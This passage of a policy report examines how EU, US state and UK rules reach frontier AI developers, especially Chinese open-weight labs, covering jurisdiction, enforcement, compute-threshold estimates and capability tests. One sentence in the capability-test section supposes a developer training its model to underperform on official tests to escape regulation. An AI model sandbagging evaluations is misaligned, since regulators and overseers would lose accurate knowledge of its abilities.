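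Supporters of the thresholds reply that states will keep them under review. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. From 2028, New York's regulator must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act.

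These reviews are only advisory. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. New York's regulator can make rules to implement its act and may consider further reporting requirements, but it has no express power to change the thresholds. In both states, changing a threshold will probably require a new statute. By the time one passes, a model that fell below the old threshold may have been available for a year or more.

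California's instructions for the review also favour familiar measures. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability threshold gives developers poor advance notice, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it. But capability would be easier to verify than compute for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them.

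### Suing a company abroad

Even when a developer meets every test in the statute, a state needs a court with power over the company to enforce the law against it. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits that power. A court can usually hear a case against an out-of-state company only if the company deliberately directed its activity at the state, the claim arises from or relates to that activity, and a trial there would be reasonable.

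In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court read the first requirement broadly. Briskin, a Californian, had bought goods from an online shop that used the Canadian company Shopify to process payments. He accused Shopify of installing tracking software on his phone and collecting his data without consent. Shopify argued that it had not targeted California because it treated Californians like everyone else. The court ruled that a company need not single out a state. It was enough that, as Briskin alleged, Shopify had knowingly done business with people in California and put software on their devices there.

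The ruling would help California against a developer that runs a chatbot or sells access to a model there, because such a company has accounts, payments and usually a rough location for each user. It does not bind California's state courts, where the Attorney General would probably sue, though they may find it persuasive. It also concerned an alleged invasion of privacy on a user's phone, and applies less obviously to a failure to publish a safety report.

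A developer that only publishes weights has a better defence to jurisdiction, because it uploads files to a repository and may know nothing about the people who download them. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against an English manufacturer whose machine had reached the state through an American distributor. The manufacturer had wanted to sell to the United States as a whole, but a majority of the justices did not think it had done enough to target New Jersey.

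New York might get around this problem because Hugging Face, the most widely used repository for open-weight models, is based in New York City. A foreign developer that publishes models on Hugging Face therefore makes regular use of a New York company's services. The state's highest court held in *Licci v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2012) that a foreign bank had transacted business in New York by repeatedly using an account at a bank there. It is an open question whether repeated uploads to Hugging Face would also count as transacting business, since the files may be stored on servers outside the state and a developer has little reason to care where the repository has its office.

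Under a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause, the Constitution also restricts state laws that interfere with trade between states or with foreign countries. Pork producers used this doctrine to challenge a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight spaces. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the law affected how farmers elsewhere raised their animals. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state.

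That decision helps California and New York, whose rules affect how companies train and test models elsewhere. But the pork law regulated sales in California, and the Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere between people with no connection to the state. New York's act comes closest to being such a law when the only connection to New York is a customer running downloaded weights there.

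A foreign developer could also argue that a state law interferes with US foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, because it conflicted with the president's foreign policy. SB 53 is also a disclosure law, but it treats foreign and American developers alike. It would be harder to challenge this way unless the federal government had made an agreement with China on the same subject.

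If a court accepts the case, the state must formally deliver the papers. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on serving legal documents abroad, but objects to service by post. So the state would have to send the papers, with a Chinese translation, to China's Ministry of Justice and wait for Chinese authorities to deliver them, which can take many months. The treaty covers only civil and commercial matters, and Chinese officials might decide that a state's claim for a penalty is neither. They can also refuse any request they consider a threat to China's sovereignty or security.

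A foreign company with an American subsidiary is easier to serve with a lawsuit. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claimant to serve a German carmaker through its US subsidiary without using the Hague Service Convention.

If the company stays away, a court can enter a default judgment, but the state still has to collect the money. Chinese courts sometimes enforce American judgments. In 2017, a Wuhan court enforced one from Los Angeles in a private dispute over the sale of shares. But courts in most countries refuse to collect penalties owed to a foreign government, and American courts have long followed the same rule. In *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), the Supreme Court refused to help Wisconsin collect penalties from a Louisiana insurer that had not filed a statement required by Wisconsin law. Since the rule has blocked collection even between American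 states, California has little prospect of collecting a penalty from a company in Beijing.

Like the European Commission, a state can in practice expect to collect fines only from property within its reach. For a state, that means property in the United States, and a laboratory that publishes weights from China may have none there. A state could also seek an injunction, a court order to stop breaking the law, but a company that ignores a fine can also ignore an injunction.

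### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Federal officials and some members of Congress want to replace state AI laws with a single national approach. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge those that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

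An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override state law, and an agency can do so within powers Congress has given it. Otherwise the administration must persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, takes a similar position and has opposed every federal attempt to override state law since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* describes litigation over Colorado's AI law as the test case. Colorado passed that law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by automated decision systems, so a ruling on it may not determine whether the frontier laws survive.

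A more direct threat to these state laws appeared in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as covering state laws related to AI development. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

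The effect of a federal override of state development rules would depend largely on how Congress defined "development". A safety framework covers how a company assesses and secures a model before release, so the override would probably suspend the requirement to have one. The duty to publish a report arises when a company releases a model, so a state could try to defend it as a deployment rule. California and New York already allow developers to meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard, if the state has approved that standard as at least equivalent. Neither state's act offers this option for safety frameworks.

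By the end of November 2026, Congress had not overridden the three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard in practice, because frontier developers will offer their models in all three states. This is persuasive for companies with American customers, but a federal override would change little for a laboratory without any.

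## What the United Kingdom can and cannot require

No British statute requires the developer of a frontier model to guard against its misuse. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The government cannot demand access to a model or halt its deployment, for example, and developers don't have to report serious incidents or produce evidence of safety before a release. The UK relies on laws about data protection, product safety, online content and other subjects, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

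### The promised AI bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the idea in vaguer terms that July in the King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to create such rules, and ministers were arguing against one.

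*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said around the time of Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thinks this is an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training.

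Copyright law also has a territorial limit. Getty Images, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of infringing copyright by training an image model on its photographs, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Even a ban on training in Britain would not affect a model trained in China or California and then offered to British users.

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for".

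Some evidence suggests that developers hold models back from regulated markets. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites these figures as a warning against regulation. But the UK reached 7% without a frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain those delays. This warning also applies less to open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights worldwide cannot easily keep them out of one country.

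### Testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) employs more than 100 technical specialists, but it is not a regulator. Developers voluntarily let it test their models before release. A company that declines breaks no law and can still sell its model in Britain. If AISI finds a danger that the company's own assessment missed, it can advise the company to delay the release but cannot order a delay.

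Companies still have reasons to cooperate. AISI's specialists may find a flaw that a company's own staff missed, and a good relationship with the government may help the company win public contracts. These reasons matter less to a company that sells little in Britain.

AISI's access also depends on the US government. The White House blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Narayan's statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after talks with developers and the US government. If those talks had failed, Britain could not have legally required access.

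AISI can test published weights without anyone's consent, so it can study Chinese open-weight models even if their developers don't cooperate. But it can download the weights only when everyone else can. If it then discovers that a model gives useful help with a weapon, it can warn hospitals, companies and other governments, but it can't get the copies back. The MPs' committee treats irreversible releases and the lack of access to models as separate gaps.

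### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 19 October 2026 the government tabled a late amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. This was the nearest thing to a binding rule on AI developers. The rest of the bill updates the security duties of essential services such as energy, health and water, and of companies that supply them with computing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

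Smith, who opposes the amendment, thinks it would have a much wider effect. On her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The amendment would reach these developers through the companies that use their models. If an electricity company built a system on an open-weight model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service. Moonshot AI might then have duties in Britain because an electricity company had downloaded Kimi K3, even if Moonshot had never dealt with that company.

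It is too early to know whether the government would use the power this way. The details will come in secondary legislation, after a consultation with industry, and Reynolds's rejection of mandatory testing suggests that ministers intend something narrower. The bill was also not yet law. The Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

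Even on Smith's reading, a regulator would have more power over the electricity company than over a laboratory in Beijing, because it could tell the company to stop using the model. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August the government floated a ban on essential services buying from risky suppliers. Such a ban could keep a hospital from relying on an unsafe model, but it would not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack the hospital.

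### What the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 already binds foreign companies. It requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children from pornography and other harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it.

The Act applies only to services with links to the UK, but a company does not need a British office to have them. Any one of three links is enough:

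- The service has a significant number of UK users.
- The UK is one of its target markets.
- People in the UK can use the service, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

A popular Chinese chatbot would probably meet the first condition. The third can cover a service that has never sought British customers. None of the conditions depends on training compute or revenue, so a small company with a small model can fall under the Act.

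The Act must also cover the type of service in question, and Parliament wrote the Act mainly with social media and search engines in mind. Ofcom's open letter of November 2024 explained how the Act applies to AI. The Act covers a website if its users can share AI-generated material, or chatbots they have built, with one another. An AI tool that searches several websites or databases counts as a search service. A tool that generates pornography must check its users' ages. The Act does not cover a chatbot that does none of these things and only converses with one person at a time.

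This exclusion limited Ofcom's response in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, Musk's social network, where many of the images appeared. But it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service because of the way the Act treats chatbots.

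In February the government promised to apply the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots. It used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament, to give ministers the power to extend the Act by regulations, rather than writing the new duties into the Act.

The same legislation makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Because the tool must be "made or adapted" for that purpose, the offence covers a person who retrains an open-weight image model to produce such images, but not the developer of the original general-purpose model. A further provision lets ministers authorise developers and child-protection charities to test whether a model can produce these images. Previously, a tester who succeeded could have committed an offence. The provision doesn't require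 developers to run these tests.

These rules cover content. They do not require a developer to find out whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or to prevent it from doing so. The closest overlap is with terrorism, where a bomb-making manual on a covered service may be illegal content that the service has to deal with. A chatbot's advice on growing a pathogen or finding a flaw in a company's software might not be illegal content.

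The Act also barely applies to a model that people run on their own computers, since nobody is then providing them with an online service. A repository such as Hugging Face probably counts as a covered service, because its users upload files for others to download. The repository would have to take action against a model that someone had adapted to produce child abuse images, but the Act gives it no reason to remove a general-purpose model with weak refusals.

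Other laws punish the person who misuses a model. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to hack, or to supply a program or data in the belief that someone is likely to use it for hacking. Model weights are data, so a prosecutor could in theory bring a case against a developer. It would be difficult to prove that the developer of a general-purpose model held that belief, because most people use such a model for ordinary work.

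### Ofcom's record against services abroad

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, the limit would be £18 million, which is more than a fifth of its 2025 revenue. Ofcom can also demand information, and ignoring a demand can be a criminal offence. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a website, or internet providers and app stores to block access to it. The Act calls these orders business disruption measures.

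The American message board 4chan has tested these powers. It has no office in the UK and maintains that British law does not apply to it. In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content on the site, and in June asked for its worldwide revenue, which Ofcom needs to work out the maximum fine. 4chan answered neither request. In August 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that Ofcom's demands violated their right to free speech under the US Constitution.

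Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests, and added £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay. In March 2026 Ofcom fined the site another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks for pornography.

4chan is an extreme case because it has almost nothing in Britain to lose. Companies with British customers have often complied. Many of the largest pornography sites introduced age checks when the duty took effect in July 2025, and some smaller services blocked British users to avoid the Act. X restricted Grok's editing of pictures of real people within days of Ofcom opening its investigation, although several other governments were pressuring it at the same time.

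A Chinese laboratory could fall into either group. One that sells subscriptions to British users has revenue that Ofcom could threaten, while one that only publishes weights is closer to 4chan's position. Ofcom can at least ask a court to block 4chan's website, but blocking a laboratory's website would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

### Whether to copy American restrictions on Chinese models

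Because British law has so little power over Chinese developers, the government could restrict their models instead. In July 2026, when the US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, Chatham House argued that Britain should not follow. It said a ban would most hurt British firms that cannot afford the fees of the largest American laboratories, and would control who may use a model without making any model safer. It argued that Britain would do better to build on AISI's ability to test models from every country.

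The argument about cost is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Chatham House cites an estimate from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. The estimate covers only firms that have already chosen open models, and some of them could switch to an American or European model, though perhaps a less capable one.

The MPs' committee gives reasons for more concern about Chinese models. It notes that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release, and that they could become widely embedded in the British economy. A model's origin may be a poor guide to its behaviour, as Chatham House says, but it affects what the government can do when something goes wrong. British officials can ask OpenAI to fix or withdraw a model, but they have no comparable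 way to deal with a flaw in weights that a Chinese company has published.

This is a better argument for keeping Chinese models out of power stations and hospitals than for banning them altogether. A ban would stop law-abiding companies from using the models, but someone planning a cyberattack would probably ignore it and could still get the weights from abroad.

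## The tests applied to particular developers

British law has no size test for AI developers, but the EU and the American states do, so a few figures about a company are enough to estimate which rules cover it. The EU's safety duties apply if a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations or the Commission designates the model. The heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to developers that pass both 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in revenue the year before.

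The table below covers eight developers and an invented ninth, a ten-person group that trains a small model in a country without an AI law and gives the weights away. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so most of the compute figures are estimates.

| Developer | Compute against 10^25 and 10^26 | Revenue against $500 million | Territorial link | Practical enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
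| OpenAI | Above 10^25, almost certainly above 10^26 | Above | Headquarters in California, sales in the EU | Fines and court orders |
| Anthropic | Above 10^25, almost certainly above 10^26 | Above | Headquarters in California, sales in the EU | Fines and court orders |
| Meta | Above 10^25, probably above 10^26 | Above | Headquarters in California, subsidiary in Ireland | Fines and court orders |
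| Mistral | Above 10^25, uncertain for 10^26 | Probably below in 2025 | Headquarters in Paris | Fines and orders in the EU |
| Alibaba | Uncertain for the newest Qwen models | Above | Cloud customers in the EU and US | Pressure on its foreign cloud business |
| DeepSeek | About level with 10^25, below 10^26 | Unknown | App, paid access and downloads | Action through app stores and hosts |
| Moonshot AI | Very probably above 10^25, below 10^26 | Uncertain | Paid access and downloads | Loss of paying customers |
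| Z.ai | GLM-5 probably below 10^25, older GLM-4 above it, both below 10^26 | Below ($105 million in 2025) | Paid access and downloads | Loss of paying customers |
| Invented offshore group | Far below both | None | Downloads only | A request to the repository |

OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Meta meet every test. Mistral is subject to the EU's full safety duties, but probably only to the lighter duties in the American states, and to those only if its models pass 10^26 operations. Among the newest models from the four Chinese developers, only Moonshot's has very probably passed the EU threshold, although Z.ai's older GLM-4 also passed it. The published figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai put their newest models well below the states' threshold.

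### Estimating training compute

As a formula, the rule of six operations per active parameter per token is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, or fragments of text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. Only active parameters count because most of these models are "mixtures of experts", which use a small part of the network for each token.

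The earlier figure for DeepSeek's V3 comes from this calculation. The model has the same design as the company's R1 model, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026) puts V3's training text at 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

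or a third of the EU's threshold.

The same calculation works for newer models. The developers' technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025), *Kimi K3* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026), give parameter counts. *DeepSeek-V4* and *Kimi K2* also give token counts. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5, the ranges below assume between 15.5 trillion tokens, the figure for K2, and 33 trillion, the figure for V4-Pro.

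| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 0.97–2.1 × 10^25 | 97–206% |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 3.7–7.9 × 10^24 | 37–79% |

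Kimi K3 would pass the EU threshold if it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, so it would fall short only if Moonshot used hardly more text than for K2 and very little compute in later training. It would need about 160 trillion tokens to pass the states' threshold, nearly five times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. GLM-5 would need about 42 trillion tokens to pass even the lower EU threshold. Z.ai's later GLM-5.2 is probably in a similar position if it uses the same base model, though any further training adds to the total.

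The research group Epoch AI is the best source for developers that publish less. Its list from about mid-2025 contains 33 models above 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. Its range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, straddles the states' threshold.

When Epoch AI doesn't know a model's size or training data, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

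Few models had passed 10^26 operations when California wrote its law. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first. Later that year USSC, an Australian research centre, counted only three models that met California's tests. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic very likely exceed it, given how much computing power these companies have added since 2025.

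### Revenue

Under the affiliate rule, California and New York count the whole Alibaba group's revenue, whichever subsidiary trains the Qwen models. That revenue was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, mostly from online shopping, so only the compute test is in doubt. A Qwen model trained on 33 trillion tokens would pass the EU threshold at about 51 billion active parameters and the states' threshold at about 505 billion. At the rental prices used earlier for SB 1047, the larger run would cost about $139 million, or a thousandth of the group's annual revenue. Alibaba could easily afford that, but it would also need to get enough chips.

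DeepSeek is harder to classify. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, and if he controls both, the states would add their revenues together. A hedge fund that managed $10 billion, charged a 1% fee and kept a fifth of the profits would take in $500 million in a year when its investments gained 20%. DeepSeek's tier could therefore change with the stock market.

Z.ai is the easiest of the Chinese start-ups to check because it is listed in Hong Kong and has to publish accounts. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is listed there too. Company accounts can also help with the compute test. Epoch AI compared the two companies' disclosed spending on computing with the estimated cost of their final training runs. The spending gives a rough upper limit on how much computing each company used, unless someone else provided some of it.

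Developers that charge less can sell more tokens before they meet the revenue test. Fortune (2026) gives the price of a million output tokens as $15 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. Counting output alone, Moonshot would earn $500 million after selling about 33 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek after about 575 trillion.

Customers' savings show the same effect. Huxiu reports that Lindy, which makes AI assistants, cut its costs by about 95% when it moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek V4. If customers who spent $500 million a year on Claude made the same switch with the same savings, they would spend about $25 million a year. Those who ran the weights on rented servers would pay DeepSeek nothing.

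### Territorial links and enforcement

All four Chinese developers offer something to people in Europe and the United States, but they differ in what they would lose by ignoring an order. Alibaba could lose the most because it sells cloud computing to foreign companies such as Siemens. Refusing to pay a fine could put those contracts and its property abroad at risk.

Moonshot has customers, or at least users, in California. Fortune reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for routine work. Both companies are based in San Francisco. If they pay Moonshot for access, the state could argue, as in *Briskin v. Shopify*, that Moonshot knowingly does business there. If they run downloaded weights, Moonshot can reply that it has no dealings with them. The question matters little in practice for now, because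 K3 falls well below 10^26 operations and California's duties for frontier developers don't apply.

K3's compute does matter in the EU, where Moonshot very probably has the full safety duties. The Commission can best pressure Moonshot through the company's paid service. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of computing power. With more demand than it can serve, Moonshot may not mind losing some European customers.

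The invented group trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^23 operations. That is enough for the Commission to treat the model as general-purpose, but it is 6% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The group has no customers, staff or bank account in any of these places. If officials had legal grounds, they could ask Hugging Face to remove the files, but the group could upload them somewhere else.

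### Why the compute estimates are fragile

DeepSeek V4-Pro is so close to the EU threshold that small omissions from the estimate of its training compute decide whether it crosses. The estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. DeepSeek then trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

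V4-Pro needs another 3 × 10^23 operations to pass the threshold. Reinforcement learning takes roughly eight operations per active parameter per token, two to produce the text and six to learn from it, so about 760 billion tokens of practice would be enough. That is 2.3% of the text DeepSeek used in the first stage. To train and evaluate K3, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are sealed environments where a model can practise using software. That many sessions of 15,000 tokens each would produce about 770 billion tokens.

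V4-Pro's total therefore probably exceeds 10^25, but DeepSeek could argue against counting all of it by describing its specialists as "parent" models, whose training the Commission leaves out of the count. California's rule appears less favourable to this argument. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that the state counts reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. This makes no difference for V4-Pro, which is far below California's threshold.

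The way a developer counts parameters can also affect the compute estimate. Z.ai's figure of 40 billion for GLM-5 leaves out the output layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into words. The dimensions Z.ai published imply that this layer has about 950 million parameters, so including it would raise the estimate by 2.4%. An increase of that size would close most of V4-Pro's remaining gap.

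Synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training, adds to the uncertainty because outsiders seldom know how much a developer produced or discarded. Some synthetic data comes from other companies' models. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Inkling's total does not include the operations used to train K2.5.

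Employees know much more about these totals than outsiders do. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report suspected breaches to the AI Office. The channel could help in Paris or San Francisco, but an engineer in Beijing would take a much greater risk by reporting an employer to a foreign government.

Better training methods make the threshold less meaningful even when a model's compute is known. Moonshot reports that K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If that is right, a model the company trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 would roughly match one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 using its methods from a year earlier. At that rate, it would take about two and a half years for a model at the EU threshold to match one that had previously needed 10^26.

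Training compute can be a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4, from January 2024, took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. Z.ai's GLM-5 is far more capable and probably took fewer. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, which was trained with a quarter of the compute specified in the EU threshold, matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on reasoning tasks when given enough time.

A shortage of chips has encouraged Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company had concentrated on research and efficiency because it could not simply add more computing power. American export controls on chips may therefore have helped keep Chinese models below American compute thresholds.

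### Lower thresholds or a capability test

The Commission recognised the problem soon after DeepSeek became famous. According to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in 2025 that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time and that measures of capability should supplement it. He also noted that many models were already above the threshold, which is an argument for raising it.

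If the EU lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^24, it would cover V4-Pro, GLM-5 and even the two-year-old V3, but not V4-Flash. A threshold of 10^24 would cover V4-Flash, but also many older and weaker models whose developers would have to write risk assessments for little benefit.

The states would have to lower both the compute threshold and the revenue test to have much effect. If they cut only the compute threshold, to 10^25, Moonshot would probably become a frontier developer, and so would Z.ai because of GLM-4. Each would have only the lighter duties, which carry no fines, unless its revenue had passed $500 million. If they cut only the revenue test, to $100 million, Z.ai would meet it but still not count as a frontier developer. To apply the full duties to Z.ai's work on GLM-5, they would need to cut the revenue test to $100 million and the compute threshold to between a thirteenth and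 a twenty-seventh of its present level. For Alibaba, lowering the compute threshold alone would be enough.

A capability test would change the table more. If a law covered every model at least as capable as the best one available eight months earlier, V4-Pro would just qualify on CAISI's results and GLM-5.2 would qualify easily. Kimi K3, which came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work when Moonshot released it, would also qualify. Mistral, which the EU's compute test covers, could fall outside this law if its best model were more than eight months behind.

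The result would depend on which capabilities the law measured and how. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of a model released six months earlier, but its cyber skills were similar to those of one released only four months earlier. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Scores also depend on the prompt, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without one that Z.ai supplied. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could leave out such a prompt, or train its model to do badly on the official tests.

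A relative test would also share a weakness of the EU's comparison with the most advanced models, since a dangerous model could fall outside the rule as better ones appeared. Legislators could instead set a fixed standard, such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. That would fit the purpose of a misuse rule better, but it would gradually cover smaller developers as efficiency improved, including groups like the invented one. It would also cover people who had only altered someone else's capable model, since the altered version would have nearly the same abilities.

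The EU can already combine the two kinds of test because it can designate models below the compute threshold. California and New York have no such power. If their legislatures adopted a capability test, the states would have a stronger legal claim against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but collecting a fine in China would be no easier.

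## Withholding models and blocking regions to stay outside the rules

A developer that doesn't want to follow a region's rules can try to keep its model out of that region. So far companies have done this mostly because of privacy, content or competition law, but the same methods might also keep a model outside misuse rules.

### Ways to keep a model out

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withhold it from a region or launch it there later, which leaves time to change the product or satisfy a regulator. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the US and UK in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator objected that Google had told it too little about privacy. Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the US, and blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition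 law.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office offered to work closely during the first year with companies that signed the Code of Practice, so that the AI Act would not cause similar delays in bringing their models to the EU.

A company whose service is already running can block people by location or by account. For instance, it can estimate a visitor's country from their internet address or check a customer's billing address. Blocking works only while someone controls access to the model.

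Developers that publish weights can instead exclude a region in the model's licence. People in that region then have no legal permission to use the model, but the licence does not stop them from downloading the files. The developer could sue someone who ignored the exclusion, if it found out.

### The models companies withheld and the laws they named

Meta used both a licence exclusion and a location block for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024. For the multimodal versions, which can process images as well as text, the licence gave no rights to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. Durner quotes this clause in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* and also found that Meta had disabled downloads from the EU on the models' Hugging Face pages.

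The clause reappeared with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, although Meta told ptrdvn in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* that the model handled only text. The clause matters more for Llama 4 because both models Meta published in that family are multimodal.

Meta's exclusion still allows some uses of its multimodal models in Europe. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on the models and sell it in the EU, even if developers in its EU office do the work. A German employee of an American company can use the models at work but not for a personal project. The exclusion clause in the Llama 4 policy also allows Europeans to use other companies' products that contain the models.

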